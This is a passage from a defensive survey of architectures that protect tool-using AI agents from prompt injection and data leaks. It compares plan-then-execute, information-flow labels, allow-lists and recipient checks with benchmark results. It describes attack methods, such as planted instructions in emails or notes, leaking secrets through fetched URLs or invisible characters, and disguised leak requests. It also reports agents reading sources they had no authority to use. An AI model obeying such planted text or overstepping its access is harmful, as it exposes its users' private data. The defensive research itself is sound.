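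A more careful model would have sent only the IDs, but the tokens would still have been in its context, where an instruction planted in the next message could direct the model to send them. To reduce what tools return, Lin and colleagues suggest splitting broad tools into single-purpose ones. They note that web developers addressed the same problem with GraphQL, a query language in which a program lists the fields to return. They also suggest removing unneeded fields from outgoing messages, but the model would still have read those fields.

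### Ways to narrow what an agent reads

The table lists the methods roughly from weakest to strongest, based on how hard it is for a planted instruction to widen the boundary.

| Method | Who sets the boundary | Could a planted instruction widen it? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to read less | The developer or user writes it, and the agent interprets it | Yes |
| Field-level queries | The agent | Yes |
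| A separate component that selects the data | A second model, from the user's task | Yes, if it sits in the data that the second model sorts |
| Choosing tools for each task | Usually a model or classifier, from the user's request | Yes, if it gets into the request, or if only the prompt enforces the choice |
| Short-lived credentials for one task | A credential service, under the operator's rules | Only if the service grants wider access at the agent's request |
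| Enabling only the needed connectors | The user or an administrator | Not unless the agent can change its own settings |
| Scoped views | The data's owner or an administrator | No, if the agent cannot reach the full data another way |

The simplest method is to tell the agent to be careful. PrivacyPeek (Zhang et al.) tested three wordings on Llama 3.3 70B, which had an exposure rate of 29.44% without any such instruction. Asking the agent to consider whether private information was involved lowered the rate to 22.93%. Assigning it the role of a privacy-aware assistant lowered it to 20.56%, and adding a list of protected categories to that role lowered it to 16.75%. The third wording was also tested on four more agents, and all five kept more than half of their original exposure. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 20.56% to 11.77%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.22% to 36.47%.

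Asking for more reasoning does not necessarily help either. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues had agents justify each planned call, the agents requested 9% more unneeded private data, perhaps because they treated a stated reason as permission. Having the agents also delete the calls they could not justify cut the amount by 43%. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that even the best model with a privacy prompt included unneeded private data in over a third of its tool calls. Instructions may fail most when the agent lacks information its task demands. *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents in this position turned to sources they had no authority to use. Telling them to follow least privilege reduced disclosure only partly, and it also lowered task success. A planted instruction can also contradict a privacy instruction, since both are text in the agent's context.

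Switching off a connector, the link between an agent and a service such as a mailbox or a drive, blocks access even if the agent ignores its instructions. It may also make the agent less likely to call tools it does not need. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues varied the number of available tools from 4 to 48, unneeded calls increased up to 24 tools and then levelled off, so slightly shortening a very long list may change little. However, switching off a connector blocks the whole service. The purchasing manager can switch off web browsing, which is not needed to answer the supplier's question, but must leave the drive on because it holds the payment date, even though it also holds the payroll.

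A system can also select tools afresh for each task, and there is good reason not to leave this to the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. In the *OverAct* tests, an exact list of permitted tools cut the ratio of tools called to tools needed from about 1.7 to 0.96, without making agents miss more of the tools they needed. But when the list also included unneeded tools, agents used those too, roughly in proportion to their number, so a nearly correct list protects much less than an exact one. These lists were also in the prompt, and a list would withstand an injection only if the software that runs the tools enforced it.

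Writing an exact list of permissions for every request is difficult. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system in which a small classifier reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the agent needs. The system can grant only permissions that the employee's department may hold. On tasks from an invented company, the department limits alone reduced access by 27.9% compared with an agent that had every permission, with riskier permissions given more weight. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%, but it also withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks.

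The classifier makes its prediction before the agent starts work, so nothing the agent reads later can change it. But Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker has influenced the task description. That could happen if the purchasing manager pasted the supplier's email into the request. The permissions are also broad. The one for reading the database accounted for a quarter of all unneeded permissions granted.

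Many databases can also restrict access to particular rows and columns. An administrator can save such a selection as a view, which looks to the agent like an ordinary table. A view for the purchasing manager's assistant might hold only this supplier's invoice numbers and payment dates. Even if a planted sentence made the assistant request every field, it would get only those two columns. Field-level queries are weaker because the agent picks the fields. The hospital agent could have requested only the fields it needed, but it requested the whole record. *Agents That Know Too Much* notes that files, by contrast, usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. The firm keeps its payments in a spreadsheet, so somebody would have to move them into a database or put the dates in a separate file.

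When nobody has prepared a view, a second model can select the data. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of this for assistants that answer outsiders' questions on a user's behalf. One model, the minimiser, reads the user's task and personal data and picks out the data the task needs. Another model talks to the outsider and sees only that selection. The outsider's messages never reach the minimiser, and any request for further data goes to the user for approval.

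The researchers tested the design on invented user profiles, in tasks such as booking a restaurant table. Some of the outsider's questions came with a false pretext, such as an alien invasion that made it urgent to reveal the user's age. An ordinary assistant running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the information it should have when the questions were plain, but only 45% when they came with a pretext. With the minimiser, it withheld 97% despite the pretexts, though it gave somewhat fewer useful answers. When the minimiser was given only the general area, such as health or scheduling, instead of the specific task, the share withheld against plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The second model could also sometimes guess a withheld name or gender from an email address.

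*AirGapAgent* assumes that the user's own data is safe to read. That holds for a profile of personal details but not for a mailbox, which is full of text written by other people. A minimiser that searched the purchasing manager's inbox for the relevant message would itself read strangers' text, and an instruction planted there could tell it to release more data.

Credentials, the digital keys that software presents to open a file or query a database, limit access at a lower level. Noyan observes that many firms give an agent one permanent set covering everything its role might require. A credential service can instead issue a key for a single task and let it expire. The service does not take instructions from the supplier's email, so an injection in the email cannot directly change which keys it issues. If the agent is allowed to request wider access, though, an injection can make it do so,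 and the protection then depends on the person or rule that approves the request.

A credential that expires quickly can still give an agent access to too much data. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act for a user in another. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that OAuth permissions cover kinds of operation, such as reading files, but aren't tied to the particular file a task concerns. The paper proposes that each service check every call, and the data it names, against what the user's task implies. The check follows fixed rules and doesn't use a model when it runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), also favours a decision at every tool call over one broad grant at the start. It describes prompt injection as untrusted text making use of the user's authority, and lists the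 build-up of data over many permitted calls among the main unsolved problems.

### Who decides what a task needs

To enforce any limit, someone has to decide where $M$ ends. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person responsible for a workflow, not the agent, do this with a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field, and that doubtful items go to a human. This suits work that a firm repeats every day, such as paying invoices, but it suits a personal assistant less well because nobody has reviewed most of the requests it receives.

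Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services. Either of two permissions is enough for the task, neither includes everything the other allows, and Microsoft gives both the same privilege rating. To choose between them, somebody has to judge which data would be worse to expose, and the answer may differ between firms.

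The boundary may also have to move during a task. The payment date might turn out to depend on a disputed delivery whose details are in another file. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context and working out its permissions again from the new request. This keeps the supplier's message from influencing the new boundary, but the agent loses what it has learned so far. Asking the manager keeps that information but interrupts them, and they have to judge whether the request is genuine.

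Even a perfect boundary leaves $M$ exposed, because reading less can't protect private data that the task requires. If the supplier asked why the firm was disputing the delivery, the assistant might need the firm's confidential notes on the dispute to answer, and it would have to read them alongside the supplier's message.

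## The case for keeping private data and untrusted text apart

Supporters of separation care more about what an agent reads together than about how much it reads. They would let the purchasing manager's assistant read the confidential notes on the dispute, and much else, provided that no single context combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Designers can keep these apart by using different sessions or by having one model read while another acts.

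### The Rule of Two

Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid putting all three ingredients together. Meta turned similar advice into a design rule in October 2025. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it "can process untrustworthy inputs";
- [B] it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data";
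- [C] it "can change state or communicate externally".

Property C covers actions such as deleting a file as well as sending data out. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start again with an empty context, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent.

Meta's hypothetical Email-Bot could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders or by working without any sensitive data. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. This last option suits the purchasing manager best, because the assistant has to read both an outsider's message and a private payment date. An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems. That switch has to be permanent, because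 an instruction from a web page may still be in the context.

The rule is easy to apply but coarse. It treats both a single payment date and the entire payroll as private data, and it sets no limit on how much private data an agent may read. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and says a design that follows it can still fail if a user approves a warning without thinking.

### Fixing the plan before reading

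More elaborate designs let an agent use all three ingredients in one task but control how they interact. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
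|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
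| Dual LLM | A planning model handles a reading model's output without seeing it | Change the values that the planner passes on |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the search made from that request |

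With plan-then-execute, the purchasing manager's assistant would write its plan before opening anything: read the supplier's message, look up the payment date, and reply to the supplier. The software would then run those three calls and refuse any others. If the supplier's message contained an instruction to search for the payroll, the software would refuse the search because it isn't in the plan.

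A fixed plan prevents injected text from changing which actions the agent takes, but private data can still leak through the planned reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hidden instruction in an email could make an assistant look up extra sensitive information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) goes further and proposes splitting the work between a privileged model, the planner, and a quarantined model, the reader. The planner receives the manager's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. The reader sees the supplier's message but has no tools. When the reader extracts the invoice number, ordinary software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The software inserts the value when the planner calls a tool.

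Google DeepMind researchers pointed out a flaw in this arrangement, which Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to send the document, but the reader has to find the address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the reader can return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan but sends the document to the attacker.

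*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, gives another example. When the plan is fixed, planted text cannot add a tool call and can only make the reader's answer wrong. That can be enough to leak data, because the reader can copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. The risk therefore depends on how much the reader sees. If it receives the supplier's message together with the whole payments spreadsheet, an attacker can use a planted instruction to request any row.

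### Tracking where each value came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL system adds a record of where each value came from. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, each value carries tags that record its sources and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their history. Before every tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

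In Bob's case, the interpreter has a record that the address came from a file that an outsider could have changed. A policy can require a trusted recipient for every email, so the software would block the message or ask the user about the unfamiliar address, without any model having to recognise the attack.

The tags do not stop every leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags can miss a private fact if they follow data but not the program's decisions. Suppose a program sends one of two harmless messages depending on the reader's answer. A planted instruction can make that answer depend on a secret, so anyone who sees which message arrives learns the secret, even though neither message contains it. This method leaks very little at a time.

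Someone has to write CaMeL's security policies and keep them up to date. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that does not simply add more AI, but he worries about asking ordinary users to think about security policies. If the policies require approval too often, users start approving everything.

Reports vary widely on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. In *Twin Agent* (2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues found no successful attacks against CaMeL, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. They had cut its planning attempts from ten to three to save computing time, and put the original result at about 35%. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18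 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with its policies on, and the paper's own system completed roughly twice as many. Both unfavourable results come from researchers presenting rival designs. However, in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL did about as well as the rival system when its policies were off, which suggests that the policies caused much of the loss.

Planning in advance is even harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planner writes out every branch the agent might need, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Planted text could not add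 steps, but a fake cookie notice could make the agent take a branch that suited the attacker. The system left out CaMeL's data policies, which are difficult to apply to clicks because a click can do anything from closing a notice to deleting a file.

### Labels that rise as the agent reads

FIDES, a Microsoft system, does not need a complete plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the sets of people who may read $x$ and $y$, the people who may read something derived from both are

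$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

or those who appear in both sets. The context has a label too, which combines the labels of everything in it. This is cautious, but it is difficult to establish which parts of a context influenced what a model wrote.

The software checks the labels before each tool call. It permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. It permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the data behind it. As the agent reads more, the context's label becomes more restrictive, and the software permits fewer actions and messages.

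FIDES delays this by hiding data from the planner. If a tool's result would raise the label, the software stores the result in a variable, as in the dual LLM pattern. The planner can open the variable and accept the higher label, or it can have a reader answer a question about the contents. The software can limit the reader's answer to yes or no. That is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

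Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks using GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, no attacks succeeded against either agent, so the guarantee comes from the rules rather than from hiding data. Hiding data mainly helps the agent complete tasks under the rules.

| Agent, when not under attack | Workspace tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
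|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The number of tasks lost depends on the model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's success on travel tasks under the rules rose from 41% to 68%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. Both models in the FIDES tests are now old, so the table probably overstates how many tasks would be lost today.

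FIDES restricts direct flows of data, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls might infer private information from their order. FIDES also depends on correct labels. In the tests, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were certain to cover those attacks. A firm labelling its own mailbox and drive would not know which fields future attacks will use.

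Labels can also help when an outsider manipulates an agent without injecting instructions, for instance by inviting it to fill in a shared document. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) enforced ownership labels outside the model and kept leakage between 0% and 3.3%. Its system completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The paper did not set out to defend against prompt injection, so these results only show that an agent can use such labels and still complete nearly as many harmless tasks.

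### The supplier's email as a labelled session

Suppose the purchasing manager's firm uses labels like those in FIDES, but everything its assistant reads goes into the model's context. Each supplier may read its own row of the payments spreadsheet, while the manager and the finance staff may read every row. The table traces the supplier's question about the payment date.

| What the assistant reads | Label of that data | Label of the context afterwards | Can it email the supplier? |
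|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read | Yes |
| The supplier's message | Untrusted; manager and supplier | Untrusted; manager and supplier | Yes |
| The row for this invoice | Trusted; manager, finance staff and supplier | Untrusted; manager and supplier | Yes |
| Or the whole spreadsheet instead | Trusted; manager and finance staff | Untrusted; manager only | No |

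After looking up one row, the assistant can answer the supplier. It cannot make a payment, because the supplier's message has made the context untrusted. If that message contained an instruction to forward the payment date to a stranger, the software would block the assistant from doing so, because the stranger is not a permitted reader.

If the assistant loads the whole spreadsheet, the supplier is no longer a permitted reader of the context. The software then blocks the reply, even if the draft contains only the payment date. The assistant has written the same two sentences, but now it has to ask the manager for approval or start again in a new session.

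Hiding the data would not necessarily help. If a reader extracts the date from the whole spreadsheet, its answer inherits the spreadsheet's label, so the supplier is still not allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule that also permits a message if the planner decided to send it before seeing any untrusted text. This rule would allow the reply, but if the reader had seen the spreadsheet and a hostile message together, the reply could contain other companies' bank details.

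In an unlabelled session, loading the whole spreadsheet would cause no visible problem unless an attack came. With labels, it immediately leads to a blocked reply. Separation turns some of the danger of over-broad reading into failed tasks and requests for approval. Over-broad reading is still harmful, but developers at least have a reason to reduce it.

### What unnecessary reading has cost in tests

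Costa and colleagues saw an agent fail a Slack task after it read untrusted data it didn't need. The user had already named the channel, but the agent called a tool that listed all the channels, which made the context untrusted.

Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES designed to avoid such mistakes. It gives the planner information about the labels and rules, and requires it to justify opening a variable before doing so. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. On tasks that never required the planner to see untrusted data, the researchers attribute improvements of up to 25% to avoiding unnecessary reading. Because PRUDENTIA also gives its planner information about the rules, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading less.

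The experiments measured the effect of unneeded untrusted text, but not of unneeded private data. In the FIDES tests, the software hid only untrusted data. The worked session shows why private data should have a similar effect under the reader rule, but the experiments did not measure how often it would block real tasks.

Unneeded private data may be even harder to deal with than untrusted text. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse an untrusted email, which makes it trusted for the rest of the session. If the email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out an equivalent for private data, because whether sharing something is acceptable depends on the recipient and the situation. An assistant that has loaded the whole spreadsheet might therefore have to ask again before each message to an outsider.

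### Passing short hints between two agents

Twin Agent, which Hu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, relaxes the separation so that agents can complete more tasks. An exploring agent reads untrusted text, and only a protected agent that cannot see that text can take privileged actions. The exploring agent also sees what the protected agent has done so far, so at each step it only has to send a short hint with the information still missing for the protected agent's next decision. A separate detector blocks hints that look like injections.

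For the supplier's email, the hint might be "Supplier asks when invoice 2041 will be paid". The hint budget, or maximum length of a hint, was 100 characters in two of the benchmarks and 200 in AgentDojo. The researchers reasoned that an agent usually needs little information for its next step, whereas attacks on the strongest models tend to need long passages.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Attacks succeeding, Twin Agent |
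|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 97.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 41.5% | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 10.0% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 26.7% | 93.3% | 3.3% |

A version that allowed no hints completed none of the software bug tasks. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent's success rate on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a drop that isn't visible in its overall result.

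Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design on the software tasks. They optimised malicious hints against the protected agent and planted instructions that made the exploring agent copy out the hints every time. Some hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 runs, and the protected agent carried out the malicious action in 11 runs, or 4.7%. When they repeated those 11 runs five times each, none of the attacks succeeded again, though attackers can try more than once.

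Raising the hint budget from 50 to 200 characters let the protected agent complete more tasks but made it easier to attack. With budgets of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

The researchers say that the design provides "no formal guarantees" and that stronger attacks could defeat it. The attacks on the software tasks made the agent create or delete a file, and did not test data theft. A request to send the payroll to a certain address would also fit easily within 100 characters. If the detector missed it, the firm would be relying on the judgement of the protected agent's model to refuse the request.

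### Tasks that need all three ingredients

The main objection to separation is that many useful tasks, such as answering the supplier, need private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out at the same time. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that success on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 15 of 21 to 8 when another system, TypeGuard, enforced its policies. TypeGuard's developers observed that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". In AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, users often ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which these defences are meant to prevent.

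Supporters can reply that such tasks are a minority in some kinds of work. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that only 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks required a sequence of actions that depended on what the agent read, compared with about 43% each for banking and Slack. In principle, a planner can handle the other tasks without seeing the untrusted text. The supplier's first question is one of these, because the assistant will look up a date and reply whatever else the message says.

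People can approve exceptions to the separation. If the supplier asks about the disputed delivery, labels would stop the assistant from sending anything based on the confidential notes until the manager agreed. Kolluri and colleagues argue that it is fairer to judge separation by how often it requires such approval, because many real agents already ask for approval before any consequential action. With o3-mini, an agent that did so completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without help, while PRUDENTIA completed 59.1%, with far fewer interruptions.

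Approval protects private data only if the person refuses dangerous requests. Willison reports that in a study Anthropic published in August 2026, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine requests. People might be more careful if they received fewer requests, but the PRUDENTIA tests could not show this because the researchers assumed that people would catch the attacks.

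Another reply is to build agents for particular jobs instead of trying to secure one that can do everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this, and think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model. The purchasing manager's firm could build an agent that reads a supplier's question, looks up that supplier's invoice and replies to the address on file. This would not help someone who connects a general assistant to a mailbox, a drive and the web, because most of these designs must be built into the software that runs the agent.

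## The case for guarding what leaves rather than what is read

The firm loses something when the purchasing manager's assistant emails the payroll to a stranger or copies it somewhere a stranger can look, not when the assistant only opens it. Some researchers and developers would therefore let an agent read its user's own data fairly freely and check the steps at which it writes or sends something. In the formula for expected loss, these checks lower $P(X \mid E, F, D)$, the chance that an agent already following planted text has a way to send data out.

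OpenAI describes its defences in similar terms. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent (a source) and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink), such as sending information to a third party. The company assumes some attacks will manipulate the model, so it tries to ensure that the agent never sends sensitive information silently.

An assistant may open twenty threads and a spreadsheet to answer one email, but it sends only one reply, so there is much less to check in what leaves than in what is read. The right recipient is usually clear from the request, whereas nobody may know which files the task needs until the assistant has looked. Unlike the reader labels in FIDES, a check on the recipient does not block the reply just because the assistant loaded the whole spreadsheet.

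### Reads that also send

An agent can leak private data just by fetching a web page, because it has to send the page's full address to the website's server, and that address can contain any text the agent has access to. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log these addresses, so an attacker who runs the server can read whatever the agent put in them. The request may happen in the background, when the agent loads an image or previews a link. In the *Silent Egress* experiments, safety checks on the agent's answers missed 95% of successful attacks that used link previews.

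A defence that trusts every tool labelled read-only will miss data sent out through a web request. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) planted text that told agents to fetch an attacker's address with a read-only tool. The attack worked in 85 of 168 runs without a defence and in 69 runs with IPIGuard, which fixes a plan in advance but lets agents use listed read-only tools outside it. It never worked against the researchers' own system, also called CapLite, which treats a web address as a destination whichever tool the agent uses and allows the address only if it appears in the user's request.

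OpenAI checks whether an independent web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found the exact address an agent requests in public. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the crawler has not found it, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted websites. Many legitimate sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, so a request that starts at a trusted site may end at the attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them.

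People who handle very sensitive data can block more of the ways it could leave. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. Planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers, and OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak through connected apps. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting, but the purchasing manager, who wants an assistant that can send email, would lose a lot by using it.

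### Permitting only listed destinations

A destination allow-list lets an agent send data only to listed addresses, whatever the data contains. The firm could restrict the assistant to the addresses in its supplier register. An instruction to forward the payroll to any other address would then fail, however persuasive it was.

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared an allow-list with a planner and reader split like the one in the dual LLM pattern. The agent had to summarise a web page while holding a secret token that it was supposed to send only to one trusted server. In attacked runs, the page contained planted text. The token was fake, and the tools only recorded what the agent tried to do. The attacks targeted GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B), none newer than 2024.

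GPT-4o ignored all 200 plainly worded attempts to obtain the token. But when the planted text presented the same leak as a routine technical step, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of trials, and in every trial for two of the wordings. The researchers then tried several defences against these disguised requests on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Leaks under disguised requests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | None |
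| SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 32.5% | Not measured |
| Destination allow-list | 0% | Blocks legitimate traffic to unlisted servers |
| Planner and reader split | 0% | One in ten harmless summaries fell short |

The table shows that SecAlign's training did not solve the problem in this setting, although SecAlign had blocked every attempt in a separate test of the kind of attack its developers designed it for. Repeat runs of the same test could differ by about 13 points, so we can't conclude from the table that SecAlign made the problem worse.

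Both designs had zero leaks because of how they work. The researchers counted a leak when the token went to an untrusted server, which the allow-list forbids. In the split design, only the reader processes the page, and it never has the token. It is therefore more useful to compare the designs' drawbacks.

An allow-list works only if somebody can name all the legitimate destinations beforehand. It would allow replies to established suppliers but block one to a new supplier. Rahman and Kim did not measure how often this would happen in real work. The split does not restrict destinations, and it produced acceptable summaries for nine of ten clean pages. But summarising is an easy case for it, because nothing on the page affects what the agent has to do next.

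Allow-lists have a further advantage over filters that search outgoing messages for secrets, because they only have to recognise the address and not every form the secret might take. Rahman and Kim tested such a filter on GPT-4o with planted text that, in most cases, asked for the token in a light disguise. The filter reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. A better filter that undid the disguises the researchers had anticipated stopped all of those leaks, but one disguise they had held back for testing got through every time.

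These experiments covered a single decision. A real agent might try something else after a refusal, or spread the secret over several messages. The same kind of planted text also failed in all 48 valid trials against the ChatGPT product, for reasons the researchers could not identify, so the leak rates for the bare models are a poor guide to those of finished products.

### Checking the recipient of each message

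A fixed list of permitted recipients is awkward for people whose assistants write to somebody new every week. The alternative is to work out the list from each request. CapLite, a strict version of this approach, lets an agent send a message or make a payment only if the user has specified in the request the recipient, the amount and any other detail that determines whom the action affects. Xu and colleagues ran it on 15 open models, most of them small, and no attack succeeded in 13,935 attacked AgentDojo runs.

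In runs without attacks, however, CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for an undefended agent. Much of the loss came from small models planning badly. In 43% of the failed tasks, the plan left out a write the task needed. The strict rule is also inconvenient. If the purchasing manager asked the assistant to answer the supplier's email but didn't type the supplier's address, CapLite would have to ask for confirmation.

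*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible rule. Before the agent starts work, a model that sees only the user's request and trusted facts about the account decides where each sensitive value may come from. For example, a recipient's address might have to appear in the request, in the user's own protected records, or in content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated. Ordinary code then checks every call that changes something or sends data out, and always allows calls that only read.

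For the supplier's email, ROPE could accept the verified address the message came from, because the manager named the supplier. It would reject an address that appeared only in a stranger's email or on a web page. Rewording the planted text would not affect this check, because the code compares addresses and does not interpret the text around them.

The researchers tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark than AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan as it learns more, so a defence can do well there by holding the agent to its first plan. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require replanning and include helpful instructions in outside text. With GPT-4o mini, attacks on AgentDyn succeeded in 49.6% of cases without a defence and in 0.3% with ROPE. Without attacks, the undefended agent completed 46.7% of tasks and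 the agent with ROPE completed 36.7%. DRIFT, the best of the rival defences that kept attack success low, completed 18.3%. An automated attacker that kept revising its text against the running ROPE defence gained very little.

ROPE fails when a legitimate value appears only in text that an attacker could have written. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment, as it would have if the account number had been forged. This happened in 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked a call.

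Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in the standard tests on both benchmarks, 21 put harmful content in a message to a permitted recipient. ROPE and CapLite check who receives a message but leave the agent free to write the body, so a dishonest supplier could still try to make the agent include more than a payment date in its reply.

### Checking every call against a plan

The most direct test of whether reads need checking at all comes from Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, published in November 2026. Before the agent reads anything, a language model receives the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and the list of available tools. It writes a plan that contains:

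- the tools the task should need;
- limits on their arguments, where the request settles them, such as a named recipient;
- the order of the steps, where one depends on another.

As with plan-then-execute, planted text cannot add a tool to the plan. Ordinary code then audits each of the agent's tool calls. It blocks calls that come too early or use a tool missing from the plan, and flags calls whose arguments break a limit. In one task, a user asked who else was invited to a networking event, and the event's description contained an instruction to email an outside address. The plan listed only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit would have blocked the email and allowed the lookups.

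For the main results, Shavit replayed AgentDojo logs from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o instead of running new agents, and checked which calls the audit would have stopped. The logs contained one attack-free run for each of 97 tasks, plus 629 attacked runs. The attack succeeded in 300 of the attacked runs. He developed the audit on 21 tasks and reported results on the other 76.

The table gives two measures of attack success. The first counts an attack as successful if the audit missed its first malicious call. The second ignores lookups of the user's own data and applies the same test to the first remaining malicious call, such as an email or a payment. The flagged column counts every harmless task in which the audit flagged or blocked a call.

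| Design | Attack success, first malicious call | Attack success, harmful step | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 45.7% | 45.7% | None | None |
| Tool allow-list only | 10.2% | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allow-list and argument limits | 5.5% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full audit, including order | 3.3% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Full audit, local reads exempt | 11.4% | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
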